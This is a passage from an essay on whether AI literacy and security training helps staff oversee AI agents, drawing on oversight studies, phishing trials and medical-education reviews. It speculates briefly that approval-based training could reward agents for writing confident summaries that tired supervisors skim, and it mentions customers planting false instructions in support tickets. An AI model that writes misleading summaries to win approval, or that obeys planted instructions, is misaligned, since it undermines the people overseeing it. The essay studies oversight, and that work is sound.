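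Fewer interventions don't necessarily mean worse work, however. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The clerk's results therefore may not suffer if she gives each request less attention.

It doesn't settle her case, though. The agent was probably improving over those months. Programmers also have automated tests and colleagues who run the code, while the shop would have to build its own test to catch a refund paid to the wrong customer.

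### Watching, steering and stopping

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents work. Most had never deliberately looked at an agent's reasoning, and the few who did mostly skimmed it. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. The researchers suspect that the developers rarely watched partly because they had broken their work into small tasks, which left little to monitor. The developers put their effort in earlier, drafting plans with the agent and sometimes writing the difficult part of the code themselves.

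There is also evidence of closer supervision. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) combined 13 field observations with a survey of 99 experienced developers. The developers planned the work, supervised actively, gave agents only a few tasks at a time, and kept complex tasks and core business logic for themselves. In the more recent survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% said they watched the output and intervened when needed. The most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), while only 34% intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

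Supervision also changes with experience. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same data that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit, since the rate nearly doubled but rose by only four percentage points. The rate doesn't measure whether the interruptions came at the right moments.

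If the experienced users are right, a course that trained the clerk to approve every step carefully would be teaching her a beginner's habit. But those users are watching one agent work on a project they know, while the clerk's agent may be handling dozens of customers at once. She would have to watch totals, such as refunds per hour or the number of repeated payments to one account. That takes skill as well as attention, because she needs to know which totals are normal for an afternoon.

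Stopping the agent is easier to do but harder to justify. One of Dhanorkar's developers found that correcting a confused agent didn't help, and that the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. A programmer who does this loses half an hour, but the clerk would halt refunds for every customer in the queue. Even if she has a pause button, she may need her manager's backing to press it on a suspicion, which training can't provide.

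### Auditing afterwards

The fullest account of people auditing agents is Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy*, published in July 2026, which reports their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory for the research institute Data & Society. The laboratory's biologists and computer scientists were testing whether agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, could do ordinary research tasks in a way that scientists would accept. They ran the agents under fixed conditions and then examined the outputs, logs and failures, rather than watching the agents continuously.

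In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a light was on and when it was off. It was supposed to calculate averages for each fly and then average those across the group. The agent produced a tidy file with values inside the permitted range, and the scientists at first thought it had succeeded. When they reviewed its steps, they found that it had used a single fly instead of the whole group. The numbers were right only because that fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

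The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described an error that is even harder to see. One programming language numbers the first item in a list as zero, and another numbers it as one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting the numbering, every label shifts by one video frame, but the code still runs and the graph looks plausible.

Ryo checked for errors by plotting the movements of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the two lines don't alternate, something has already gone wrong. This check is quick, but it wouldn't reveal the one-frame shift, because the lines would still alternate.

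These overseers were experts with time to investigate, and their job was to find failures, yet they still missed the problem with the single-fly result at first. The fieldwork describes a few cases and doesn't count errors, so it can't show how often this happens. To catch the mistake, the scientists needed to know that their field averages each fly separately, which is knowledge of fly research rather than AI. The clerk would similarly need to know the refund policy and what Finance's queue looks like, and a general AI literacy course would teach her neither.

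Lack of time also limits auditing. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents answered one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log was 7,230 words long. A chatbot's answer to the same question would have fitted on one line. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions.

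People who do review an agent's work afterwards take shortcuts. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, accepted code because it passed its tests, skimmed for anything odd, and trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. The researchers regard these as sensible ways to cope with more material than anyone could read, and some surely are. The last shortcut is the most worrying for a new clerk, because she would trust the agent most on unfamiliar subjects.

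### Escalating

A person who gets a bad answer from a chatbot can discard it, but a faulty agent may repeat the same mistake with other customers until someone changes its settings. Noticing the fault is therefore useful only if staff report it to someone who can change them. Staff need to know whom to tell, and that person needs the authority and time to act.

Agents can escalate as well. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* notes that Microsoft's Agent Framework lets an agent refer a decision to a human when its confidence falls below a threshold. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Escalation can't help when the agent is confidently wrong, so the clerk still has to find those cases herself.

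Passi and Singh argue that staff need enough knowledge, a view of what the agent does and real control over it in order to intervene. They recommend that employers specify who may halt an agent, inspect its records, withdraw its access or make it redo the work, and that they give those people time and training. Otherwise the overseer becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for failures she had little power to prevent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) likewise recommends training people to communicate with agents, evaluate their abilities and recognise how they fail, but it also recommends policies on what organisations may delegate. Article 14 of the Act requires some of the same conditions, though only for high-risk systems.

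### Whether overseeing wears people down

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing an agent also erodes the skills staff need to do it. Their position paper draws on other people's studies and reports no experiment of its own. It builds on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails. A clerk who hasn't handled a refund herself for a year may no longer notice that one is odd.

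Careless approval may also reinforce itself, because developers often use people's approvals to judge and train their systems. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward agents for writing confident summaries that are easy to skim, which supervisors would then scrutinise even less.

Mitchell and her co-authors doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent asks someone to authorise actions in the middle of a changing plan. They also doubt that agents' abilities will stay the same for long enough for people to adapt. They partly accept the argument that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but point out that tired people don't read explanations closely and that an explanation can be wrong.

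The falling catch rate among Anthropic's testers fits this argument, at least over the length of a session. The slower loss of skill is harder to establish, because much of the evidence comes from other kinds of automation, from chatbots or from people's own reports. Experienced Claude Code users also interrupt the agent more often than less experienced users do, which is a reason to doubt that decline is inevitable. If the argument is right, however, one course at the start of a job would do little to prevent the decline. The paper recommends that people regularly do the underlying task without AI and learn to notice when their attention is failing.

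### Discrimination and caution

If a course leads the clerk to refuse more requests, she may have become better at recognising bad ones, or just more inclined to refuse any request. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates these two effects. Passi and Singh cite a paper by Langer and colleagues that applies the theory to the oversight of AI.

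The theory needs two numbers. A hit is a harmful request that the clerk refuses, and a false alarm is a harmless request that she refuses. Discrimination is how well she tells harmful requests from harmless ones, and caution is how readily she refuses requests of either kind. Write H for the share of harmful requests that she refuses and F for the share of harmless ones. The usual measures are

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

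where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A higher d′ means better discrimination. A lower c means more caution.

Here are invented results for a clerk who works through 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, first without training and then after one of two courses.

| | Hits | False alarms | Discrimination (d′) | Caution (c, lower is more cautious) |
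|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 10 | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| After course A | 60 | 22 | 1.03 | 0.26 |
| After course B | 60 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.75 |

Both courses raise her catches from 40 to 60, which either provider could advertise as a 50% improvement. Course A only makes her more suspicious, and she also refuses more good refunds because she is no better at telling good requests from bad ones. Course B improves her judgement and leaves her caution almost unchanged.

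The difference is large at the shop's real rate of errors. She handles 200 requests a day, and only one each working week is harmful. Course A raises the number of good refunds she refuses from about 20 a day to 44, while course B lowers it to eight. Course A also raises her chance of catching the harmful request by 20 percentage points, so she refuses about 600 more good refunds for each additional harmful one she stops.

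The extra caution could be worthwhile, depending on what it prevents. If each wrongful refusal costs the shop £1 in staff time and annoyance, 600 of them cost £600, which is reasonable for preventing a serious data leak but far too much for preventing a mistaken £30 refund. A manager could probably get some of the same caution without paying for a course, by telling staff to refuse anything doubtful.

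Anthropic's experiment shows why evaluators need both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. The 13.6% is a hit rate, and Anthropic published no matching false-alarm rate for the testers. So the drop from 17% to 5% could mean that people became worse at recognising danger as requests piled up, or that they became more willing to approve everything. Training on what dangerous commands look like might help with the first problem, but it would do little for someone who has stopped reading the requests. To tell which problem a course has fixed, an evaluator has to mix harmless requests in with the seeded errors and count how many harmless ones the clerk refuses.

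## What security-awareness courses change in what staff do

For well over a decade, employers have tested staff with phishing simulations, a form of seeded error. A phishing email poses as an ordinary message, such as a notice from the IT department, to get the recipient to click a link, enter a password or open a harmful file. In a simulation, the employer sends a harmless imitation and records who falls for it. Staff don't know when it is coming, so the result shows how they behave on a working day rather than in a quiz.

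The courses that go with these simulations are the established training most like AI literacy courses. Staff usually take them online, often once a year, because a regulator, an insurer or the employer requires it. Studies of them are therefore a good test of whether staff learn from mandated training, and whether what they learn changes their behaviour for long.

### The annual course

Ho, Mirian and colleagues' *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health through eight months of phishing simulations in 2023. Each month, every employee received one of ten fake messages, such as an announcement of a change to the vacation policy or a warning about a problem with the recipient's Outlook account. Employees failed the simulation if they clicked the link in the message.

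All of these employees also had to take a yearly cybersecurity course, with videos and quizzes that focused heavily on phishing and similar deceptions. The researchers therefore had no untrained group, so they compared people by how recently they had taken the course. Each person's deadline depended on when they joined, so in any month some employees had just finished the course and others had finished it nearly a year earlier. If the course taught something useful that people gradually forgot, the recent trainees should have clicked less.

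Employees who had recently taken the course clicked about as often as everyone else. For every additional 30 days since the course, the odds of clicking were multiplied by 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.996 to 1.000), a change that was not statistically significant. If the benefit of the course faded, this figure would be above 1, because people would click more as time passed. Employees who were overdue, having last taken the course more than a year before, clicked no more often than those who had finished it within the past month.

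These dates weren't assigned at random, and the method can't detect permanent benefits. If a course made everyone permanently more careful, people trained recently and people trained long ago would do equally well, so the figure would also be close to 1. But permanent benefits seem unlikely, because security knowledge usually fades within months.

In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) randomly assigned employees at an American financial technology company to one of three conditions: a mandatory video course with a quiz, the same course followed by interactive exercises in spotting fake emails, or no course until the study was over. Each person received one simulated phishing email within three months of the training. Of the trained staff, 10.5% clicked, compared with 9.8% of the untrained staff. Adding the exercises made no detectable difference.

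This trial is probably the closest thing to a test of an Article 4 course, but only 462 of its 12,511 participants were untrained, because the company needed almost everyone to complete the course for compliance reasons. A rough calculation from the published rates gives a 95% confidence interval from a click rate about 2 percentage points lower among trained staff to one about 3.5 points higher. The trial therefore makes a large benefit very unlikely but does not rule out a small one.

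Rozema and Davis also graded their emails with a difficulty scale from the US agency NIST. Training seemed to help more with the hard, more convincing emails than with the easy ones, where it may even have increased clicks. The 462 untrained people were spread over three levels of difficulty, so the result is too uncertain to rely on without another trial.

### Training at the moment of failure

Many employers also use embedded training, which appears on screen when someone clicks the link in a simulated phishing email. The theory is that people learn best just after a mistake. Ho's team could test this properly because the hospital had assigned employees at random to five groups of roughly 3,950 people. In the control group, anyone who clicked saw an ordinary error page. The other groups saw one of four training pages:

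- general tips on a plain web page
- general tips with interactive questions
- an explanation of the warning signs in the email they had just fallen for
- the same explanation with interactive questions

The training had a small benefit, lowering the odds of failing a later simulation by 9.5% (odds ratio 0.905, 95% confidence interval 0.863 to 0.950) and the average failure rate by 1.7 percentage points. Averaged over the ten messages, about 138 of every 1,000 untrained employees would click, compared with about 120 of every 1,000 in the training groups.

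The choice of message affected failure rates far more. Across all groups, the rates ranged from 1.8% for the Outlook message to 30.8% for the vacation policy message. The table shows the rates for five of the ten messages.

| Message | Untrained group | Range across the four training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5% to 2.4% |
| Login account | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| Open enrolment for benefits | 9.0% | 6.7% to 7.0% |
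| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

The 1.7-point figure is an average over everyone in the training groups, including the many people who had never seen a training page because they hadn't clicked on anything. The effect on those who did see one was probably larger. The average is still the right figure for an employer, because an attacker can target anyone. In the first month 9.7% of employees clicked, but by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once. Someone who passes one simulation may well fail the next, and embedded training gives them no instruction until they do.

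Most people who reached a training page barely looked at it. Depending on the format, between 37% and 51% of sessions lasted zero seconds, meaning that the employee closed the page at once, though some of these zeros may come from browsers that blocked the timer. Over half of all sessions ended within ten seconds, and more than three-quarters within a minute. In one earlier laboratory study, volunteers spent 15 minutes on their training. Employees formally completed only 24% of sessions. The rate was about the same for people seeing a page for the first time as for those who had seen one before, so they don't seem to have grown tired of the training and were probably trying to get back to work.

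The clerk's employer could prevent this by withholding the certificate until she finishes the course. But the annual hospital course was compulsory too, and Ho and colleagues suspect that making a course compulsory leads some people to click through it without engaging.

Employees who finished an interactive session had 19% lower odds of failing later than those who received interactive training without finishing it. Getting everyone to finish might not produce the same improvement, because these employees chose whether to finish, and conscientious people may be both more likely to complete a training page and less likely to click on a strange link. Ho's team argue that conscientiousness can't be the whole explanation, because employees who finished a plain page did no better than those who didn't.

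Employees only had to press a button at the bottom to finish a plain page, but they had to answer every question to finish an interactive one. They completed 33% of sessions with the general plain page and 16% with its interactive version. Those who finished the interactive version may simply have been more conscientious than those who finished the plain one.

### When training makes things worse

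*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun, 2022) found that embedded training made employees more susceptible to phishing. Over 15 months, a company with businesses in logistics, finance, transport and IT sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees. A random half would see a training page if they took a dangerous action, such as entering a password or enabling code in an attachment. The page explained what they had missed and offered a video and quizzes, but nobody had to read it. The half with training took 2,730 dangerous actions, while the other half took 2,155.

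That is 27% more, although dangerous actions were rare in both halves. About 4.6% of emails led to one with training, and about 3.7% without. So two large randomised studies found opposite effects of embedded training, each of only a percentage point or two. Ho and colleagues also cite an earlier randomised study by Caputo and colleagues that found no significant difference.

Lain's team looked for an explanation in a questionnaire. Among respondents who remembered the training page, 43% agreed that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought that the page had blocked a real attack. Only 151 of the 1,000 people the researchers invited completed the questionnaire, so this explanation is plausible but not established. It still gives reason to question the unstated assumption that training does no harm.

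In a 2024 follow-up, which Ho and colleagues summarise, Lain's team found that embedded training led to small improvements. But employees who received only an email warning them of the consequences of failing again improved just as much, so the content of the training probably isn't responsible for the improvement. According to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, the follow-up also found that sending people to training the next day worked about as well as confronting them immediately, and that compulsory training gave the most susceptible employees no additional benefit.

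Simulation records are hard to interpret without a control group, as Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) show in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*. They analysed 17 campaigns that a university sent to 19,341 faculty and staff between 2016 and 2020. Of people who clicked on one message and so saw a training page, 20% clicked on the next message, compared with 9% of those who hadn't clicked. This gap alone doesn't prove that the training backfires, because some people's jobs, habits or computer skills make them more likely to click on any message. After adjusting for such differences, they estimated that a click raised the chance of clicking on the next message by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points, depending on the method.

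Everyone who clicked also saw a page, so this estimate combines the effects of the mistake and the lesson, but the lesson clearly didn't cancel out the mistake. The effect largely disappeared when the page appealed to emotion or a rule of thumb, or when it urged people to report suspicious emails. Pages that marked up the warning signs in the email made it slightly worse. These comparisons rest on 17 pages, each paired with one message, so they could reflect differences between the messages. A manager choosing a course would probably have expected the marked-up examples to work better, since they look more educational than a rule of thumb.

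### Knowing and doing

Training looks much more effective in trials that measure what people know. *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) combined 69 studies. Training improved the things that are supposed to lead to safer behaviour, such as knowledge and attitudes, by 1.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 1.46), and behaviour itself by 0.36 (−0.09 to 0.80). If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person would rank at the 85th percentile of untrained people for knowledge and attitudes, but only at the 64th for behaviour.

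The abstract's description of this as "a clear inability of current training approaches to change behaviour" is too strong. The interval for behaviour includes zero, but it also includes a large benefit and overlaps with the interval for knowledge and attitudes. A fairer conclusion is that courses reliably change knowledge, but their effect on behaviour is smaller on average and much less certain.

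The figure for behaviour may be too high. One of the researchers explains in *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, that 33 of the studies measured behaviour, some through click rates and others by asking participants what they did. People who have just learned the right answer are likely to give it when asked. The odds ratio that Ho's team found for embedded training corresponds, by a standard conversion, to an effect of only about 0.06 standard deviations.

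The analysis also found no statistically significant differences between training methods, such as games, presentations and discussions, or between training online and in person, or alone and in a group. The researchers suspect that courses treat all security behaviour alike, and that each behaviour needs its own kind of training. An AI literacy course that covers prompting, privacy and approvals in the same hour would have the same problem.

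Knowledge from training also fades. Ho and colleagues cite several studies in which quiz results improved after training but lost the gain within four to five months, and one in which the gain disappeared after one month. Cybersecurity Dive describes a 2020 study in which training made people better at telling real emails from fraudulent ones. The improvement was still there after four months but not after six.

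With an annual course, staff would spend at least half of each year without the benefit, or 11 months if the knowledge lasts only a month. These studies mostly tested whether people could recognise phishing when asked, not what they did at work. The clerk might retain more because she would practise every day, but only if she found out which of her decisions were wrong.

### How a course can appear to work

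The training industry has impressive figures of its own, such as the 86% fall in click rates reported in Security Today's *Report Reveals Security Training Reduces Global Phishing Click Rates by 86%* (2025). KnowBe4, which also supplied the hospital's annual course, analysed more than 60,000 of its customer organisations, with over 32 million users and 493 million simulated phishing tests, and reported better results in groups that ran tests often. Jim Love, a technology commentator, argues in *Coffee With Jim* that employers mainly have to get the frequency right, because people forget training that is too rare and tune out training that is too frequent. In July 2026, Dawkins and Haney's *Beyond the Click* still described the value of simulation training as hotly debated.

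One explanation for why click rates fall much further in the industry's data than in randomised trials is that the tests get easier. If the hospital had sent the vacation message in January and the Outlook message in December, its failure rate would have dropped by 94% even if nobody had learned anything. This can happen without cheating, because a security team may start with a hard message to get the staff's attention, or repeat themes that people have come to recognise. According to Keepnet, a training company that contributed data to Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, the median click rate in email simulations was 1.4%. That could mean that staff have become very good at spotting phishing or that the tests are very easy, and it's impossible to tell which from the click rate alone.

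An untrained control group solves this problem because it gets the easier message too, but a larger sample doesn't. With 32 million users and no comparable untrained group, an analyst can measure the change in click rates very precisely and still not know what caused it. Organisations that run frequent tests may also take security more seriously in general.

The best recent evidence for training comes from *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 1,300 employees in 20 companies owned by the same European group throughout 2024. The programme was more demanding than the ones at the hospital or Lain's company. All staff had annual training and two awareness sessions, and anyone who fell for a simulation also had to complete a short corrective course before resuming normal work. Unsafe actions fell from 8.5% of emails in January to 2.8% in August,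 then rose and levelled off at about 4.2% in the last quarter.

The decline may well reflect a real improvement, since it was similar for every type of persuasion tested. New employees, who made up less than a tenth of the workforce during hiring periods, also accounted for about a quarter of failures. But they are less familiar with what normal company email looks like, so they might fail more often even if the training did nothing for their colleagues. There was also no untrained group, the 31 message templates had success rates from 0% to 36%, and the August low came when many employees were on holiday.

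Tóth's team also report that about 70% of employees who fell for one simulation never fell for another, and they present this as strong evidence for immediate feedback. The evidence is much weaker than it sounds, because falling for an email is uncommon. If training had no effect and everyone received ten emails, with the study's average 5.1% chance of falling for each, about 78% of those who fell for one would still never fall for a second. To show that feedback helped, the researchers would have needed a comparison group of employees who fell for an email and received no feedback.

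The study does fill a gap in the others, since Lain's team didn't test compulsory follow-up training in 2022. Lain's 2024 study found that it didn't benefit the most susceptible staff. Cybersecurity Dive also describes a 2019 study at an American healthcare organisation, where employees who had clicked on at least five of 15 simulated emails had to take a course but remained more likely to click than their colleagues. Compulsory follow-up could still help ordinary employees, but a randomised trial would be needed to find out.

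### Reporting suspicious messages

Sophos' *Phake phishing phundamental or pholly* passes on a fair criticism of Ho's study, which is that it looks only at clicks. Someone who ignores a phishing email protects herself, while someone who reports it can protect everyone else who received it. (Security vendors don't all agree on this point. In Fortra's *Best funded companies open most phishing attachments*, one of the company's researchers argues that click rate is the most important measure because a single click can be enough for an attacker.)

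In the randomised comparison by Rozema and Davis, trained staff reported 9.7% of the simulated phishing emails and untrained staff 8.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Verizon's 2025 breach report, as quoted by the security firm DomainTools, people with more recent training reported about 21% of phishing emails, against a base rate of 5%, but they may have differed from their colleagues in other ways.

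*Does Phishing Training Work?* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), an earlier conference poster that appears to be from the same project, found that interactive training raised reporting by 37% over the baseline group in a sample of about 4,000 people. In the larger sample of 12,511, the increase was about 11% and no longer statistically significant.

The company in Lain's study got staff to report suspicious emails without relying on a course, by adding a button to the email program and advertising it internally. Employees used the button steadily for 15 months, and those who worked at computers all day in varied jobs reported 22% of the simulated phishing emails they received. About a tenth of reports came within five minutes. In the last five months of that period, staff reports led the researchers to 252 real large-scale phishing campaigns.

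Employees who learned that they had correctly reported a phishing email also went on to report more. This comparison is less reliable than the random assignment suggests, because the researchers counted anyone who never reported one correctly as having received no positive feedback, whichever group they were in. An organisation doesn't need every employee to notice an attack if a few notice it quickly and someone acts on their reports. The same would be true of a support desk where several clerks work with the same faulty AI agent.

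### What carries over to AI agents

The lack of attention almost certainly carries over to AI training. Hospital staff left training pages within seconds because they had other work to do, and a clerk with a target for closed cases has the same reason to hurry. The gap between knowing and doing almost certainly carries over too. If people who can recognise a phishing email in a quiz still click on one at work, a clerk who can list an agent's typical errors may still approve one. The studies also suggest evaluating her course by keeping an untrained group, giving both groups equally difficult seeded errors, and testing them again after six months.

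Most phishing studies count how many bad emails people fall for but not how many good ones they wrongly distrust. Evaluations of AI courses should measure both kinds of error. Even the 1.7-point improvement could come from extra caution rather than a better ability to tell good emails from bad, and the success of simple reminders makes that explanation more likely. Extra caution does little harm with email, since an employee can usually ignore a doubtful message and wait for the sender to follow up, but the clerk can't ignore a refund request without making a customer wait.

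The source of the error is also different. A phisher is an adversary who designs each message to deceive and can change tactics once staff learn to recognise them. Most of an agent's errors involve no such intent. They come from a tool that the clerk relies on and that has been right hundreds of times that week, so she has good reason to trust it. Security courses teach people to be suspicious of strangers, which doesn't prepare them to doubt a reliable assistant. (The two problems do overlap when a customer plants false instructions in a support ticket, because the agent then passes on an adversary's deception.)

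This difference could also make training more effective for agents than for phishing. An agent that confuses lookalike accounts may keep doing so until someone fixes it, so a lesson on that fault could stay useful for months, while a lesson on last year's phishing messages may not. But many phishing emails contain visible clues, such as an odd address or a link that doesn't match its text, and a request for a wrongful refund often has no such clues.

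Embedded training gives immediate feedback, but its benefit in the randomised trials was small or absent. The clerk would get comparable feedback only if the shop planted errors in her queue and told her which ones she missed. The course would then become practice with the system itself, and we can't predict from phishing studies how well that would work.

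## How far accredited medical courses change clinical practice

Medicine has far more evidence on training than computer security does, and the results are more encouraging. Researchers have run more than 200 randomised trials of courses for doctors, nurses and other clinicians, and many measured what the clinicians did with patients afterwards. If courses reliably change what people do at work, these trials should show it.

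Continuing medical education is the training that clinicians take after they qualify. Most American doctors need it to keep their licences. According to the Federation of State Medical Boards' *Continuing Medical Education Board-by-Board Overview* (2026), 63 of 67 licensing boards require at least 15 hours a year, and 55 prescribe some of the topics. Doctors in Illinois, for example, have to take an hour each on sexual harassment prevention and implicit bias every three years, and an hour on opioids every six.

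Under American Medical Association rules, doctors earn one credit for every 60 minutes at a live course, whether or not they do anything differently afterwards. Licensing boards that audit doctors tend to check these hours. Colorado's board, for instance, may audit up to 5% of renewals a year and ask for proof that the doctor completed the courses.

### What accreditors check

The main American accreditor is the Accreditation Council for Continuing Medical Education (ACCME), which approves the organisations that run courses rather than each course. ACCME's *Accreditation Criteria* require these organisations to identify gaps in their learners' practice, design courses to close them, and analyse what changed as a result, which is more than Article 4 requires of employers.

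But the provider can choose to look for changes in competence, performance or patient outcomes. ACCME's *Analyzes Change* defines competence as what people would do if they could, and performance as what they do in practice. A provider can therefore comply by asking doctors how they would treat an imaginary patient. The equivalent for the clerk would be a quiz question about a doubtful refund.

Providers don't have to prove that their courses improve performance to be accredited, but doing so can help them earn a higher grade, Accreditation with Commendation, which lasts six years instead of four. A provider that chooses the criterion in ACCME's *Improves Performance* has to demonstrate improvement in at least 10% of its activities, so it may have no such evidence for the other 90%.

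Many providers do more than the minimum. ACCME (2026) counted 242,511 accredited activities in 2025. Providers measured competence in 95% of them, knowledge in 74%, performance in 39% and patients' health in 12%. The figure for performance compares well with American companies in the mid-1990s, which looked at behaviour after only about a tenth of their courses. However, these percentages don't show how often the things measured improved.

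An accredited AI course might come with assurances similar to those for medical courses. Accreditation of this kind should rule out courses with no clear purpose, and ACCME also polices teachers' financial ties to drug companies. But the shop couldn't learn from accreditation whether clerks who took the course check more refunds than clerks who didn't.

### The 215 trials

Randomised trials can show how far medical courses change clinical practice. Cochrane, an organisation that compiles evidence on health care, reviewed 215 trials of courses, seminars and workshops in *Continuing education meetings and workshops* (2021), by Forsetlund, O'Brien and colleagues. The trials involved more than 28,167 health professionals, most of them doctors.

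The main analysis compared professionals who had a meeting, alone or as the main part of a larger programme, with those who had none. Many trials recorded a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a doctor followed a recommended practice. The table gives the gains in percentage points, adjusted for initial differences between the groups.

| Outcome | Mean gain | Median gain | Middle half of results |
|---|---|---|---|
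| Following recommended practice | 6.79 | 4.00 | 0.29 to 13.00 |
| Patient outcomes | 3.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 to 4.00 |

Suppose 50 of 100 supervisors check their agent's log every day. A course with the median effect would raise that number to 54, and one with the mean effect would raise it to about 57. The mean is higher because a few courses were very successful. The effect in a quarter of the comparisons would leave the number at 50 or lower it, while the effect in another quarter would raise it to 63 or more.

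At the median, the employer has to train 25 people to get one more person to check the log, which takes 25 hours of paid time if the course lasts an hour.

Patients' outcomes improved less than doctors' practice, as the fifth premise would lead us to expect. A patient may not recover even if the doctor follows the recommendation, or might have recovered anyway. Similarly, a supervisor can check an AI agent's log and still miss errors. If supervisors who check the log find half of the errors and those who don't check find none, increasing the number who check from 50 out of 100 to 54 would raise the share of errors found from 25% to 27%.

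Some trials measured outcomes on a scale instead, for example by counting how often something happened. In these trials, the median improvement was 20% for practice and 2% for patients. Unlike the four percentage points, the 20% is relative to the control group's average, so a small change can produce a large percentage if that average is low.

Cochrane rates the certainty of these results as moderate and concludes that meetings "probably slightly improve" practice. This claim is modest but causal, and it rests on more trials than any claim about phishing courses. The reviewers think further trials against untrained groups are unlikely to change the conclusion, so they don't plan to update this part of the review.

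The reviewers also compared meetings with other ways of changing what professionals do, such as text messages, fees and office systems. Meetings did better by about 10 percentage points on average. This suggests that training isn't always the weakest option, but the result comes from only six trials, and the reviewers rate its certainty as low.

### Why the average can't predict one course

The 95% confidence interval for the mean gain in practice is 6.62 to 6.97 points. This interval describes how precisely the reviewers estimated the average across many different courses. The gain from a single course could fall well outside it, so a manager can't use it to predict how much a particular course will improve checking.

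The shop is buying one course, so the spread from 0.29 to 13.00 is more useful to it than the interval, although that spread covers only half of the results.

The published interval may be too narrow even for the average gain. If the 65 comparisons behind it roughly followed a bell curve, that spread would imply a standard deviation of about 9.4 points, and the interval for their unweighted mean would extend about 2.3 points either side. The published interval extends less than 0.2 points either side, so it can hardly account for the differences between courses. It is safer to say that the mean gain is somewhere between 4 and 9 points.

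### Which courses did better

In the Cochrane review, courses seemed to improve practice more when they taught simple behaviours, dealt with important outcomes, and asked people to do more of something rather than less. Larger improvements were also associated with poor initial practice, good attendance, shorter meetings, take-home material and respected colleagues as teachers. In a further exploratory analysis, goal-setting, feedback and comparison with colleagues also looked helpful.

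A short course that teaches the clerk to open the order record before every approval would have several of these features. She would add one simple step, and she has plenty of room to improve if she rarely opens the record now. A course on "responsible use of AI" has hardly any of these features.

Designing a course from this list would be a mistake, however, because nobody randomised the features. Each trial randomised people to a course or no course, and the reviewers compared results across trials. Organisers may run short meetings when the problem is easy and long ones when it is hard. If so, short meetings would have better results even if length made no difference. Some findings look odd enough to make an explanation like this likely. Improvements were smaller in trials with skills training or follow-up prompts, perhaps because organisers add these when they expect people to struggle.

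The reviewers also tested 22 possible explanations in their main analysis. At the usual significance threshold, about one of 22 unrelated features would look important by chance. Trials with a high risk of bias tended to report larger effects, so a feature common in those trials could look effective for that reason alone.

These associations are unstable, as the findings on lectures show. In the 2021 analysis, lectures were associated with somewhat better results than interactive sessions. *Improving knowledge and changing behavior towards guideline based decisions in diabetes care*, a study of a course for doctors, reports that the 2009 edition found a median gain of 6 points, with larger effects when courses combined lectures and interactive work. A 2007 review by Mansouri and Lockyer, summarised in *Effective in-service training design and delivery*, also favoured interactive courses,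 especially for small groups from one discipline.

Only a few trials have compared the formats directly. Cochrane found three with yes-or-no measures of practice, covering 370 professionals, and rated the certainty of their evidence as very low. This is too weak to justify paying much extra for a course merely because it is interactive, or choosing a lecture because of the 2021 result.

The finding about simple behaviours is a little more secure, since both editions linked complex behaviours with smaller effects, though the editions aren't independent because the later one includes many of the same trials. The finding also makes sense, because it is easier to teach the clerk to open the order record than to notice a false claim about Finance in a fluent message.

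Trials with shorter follow-up also reported larger improvements, as we would expect if doctors gradually went back to their old habits. But this too is a comparison between different trials, so it is only weak evidence of the kind of fading that researchers have measured in phishing training.

### From courses to mandates

Most of the Cochrane trials tested courses, not laws that make everyone take them. A mandate could change practice less than a course in a trial because it brings in people who don't want to be there, or more if those people have the most to learn.

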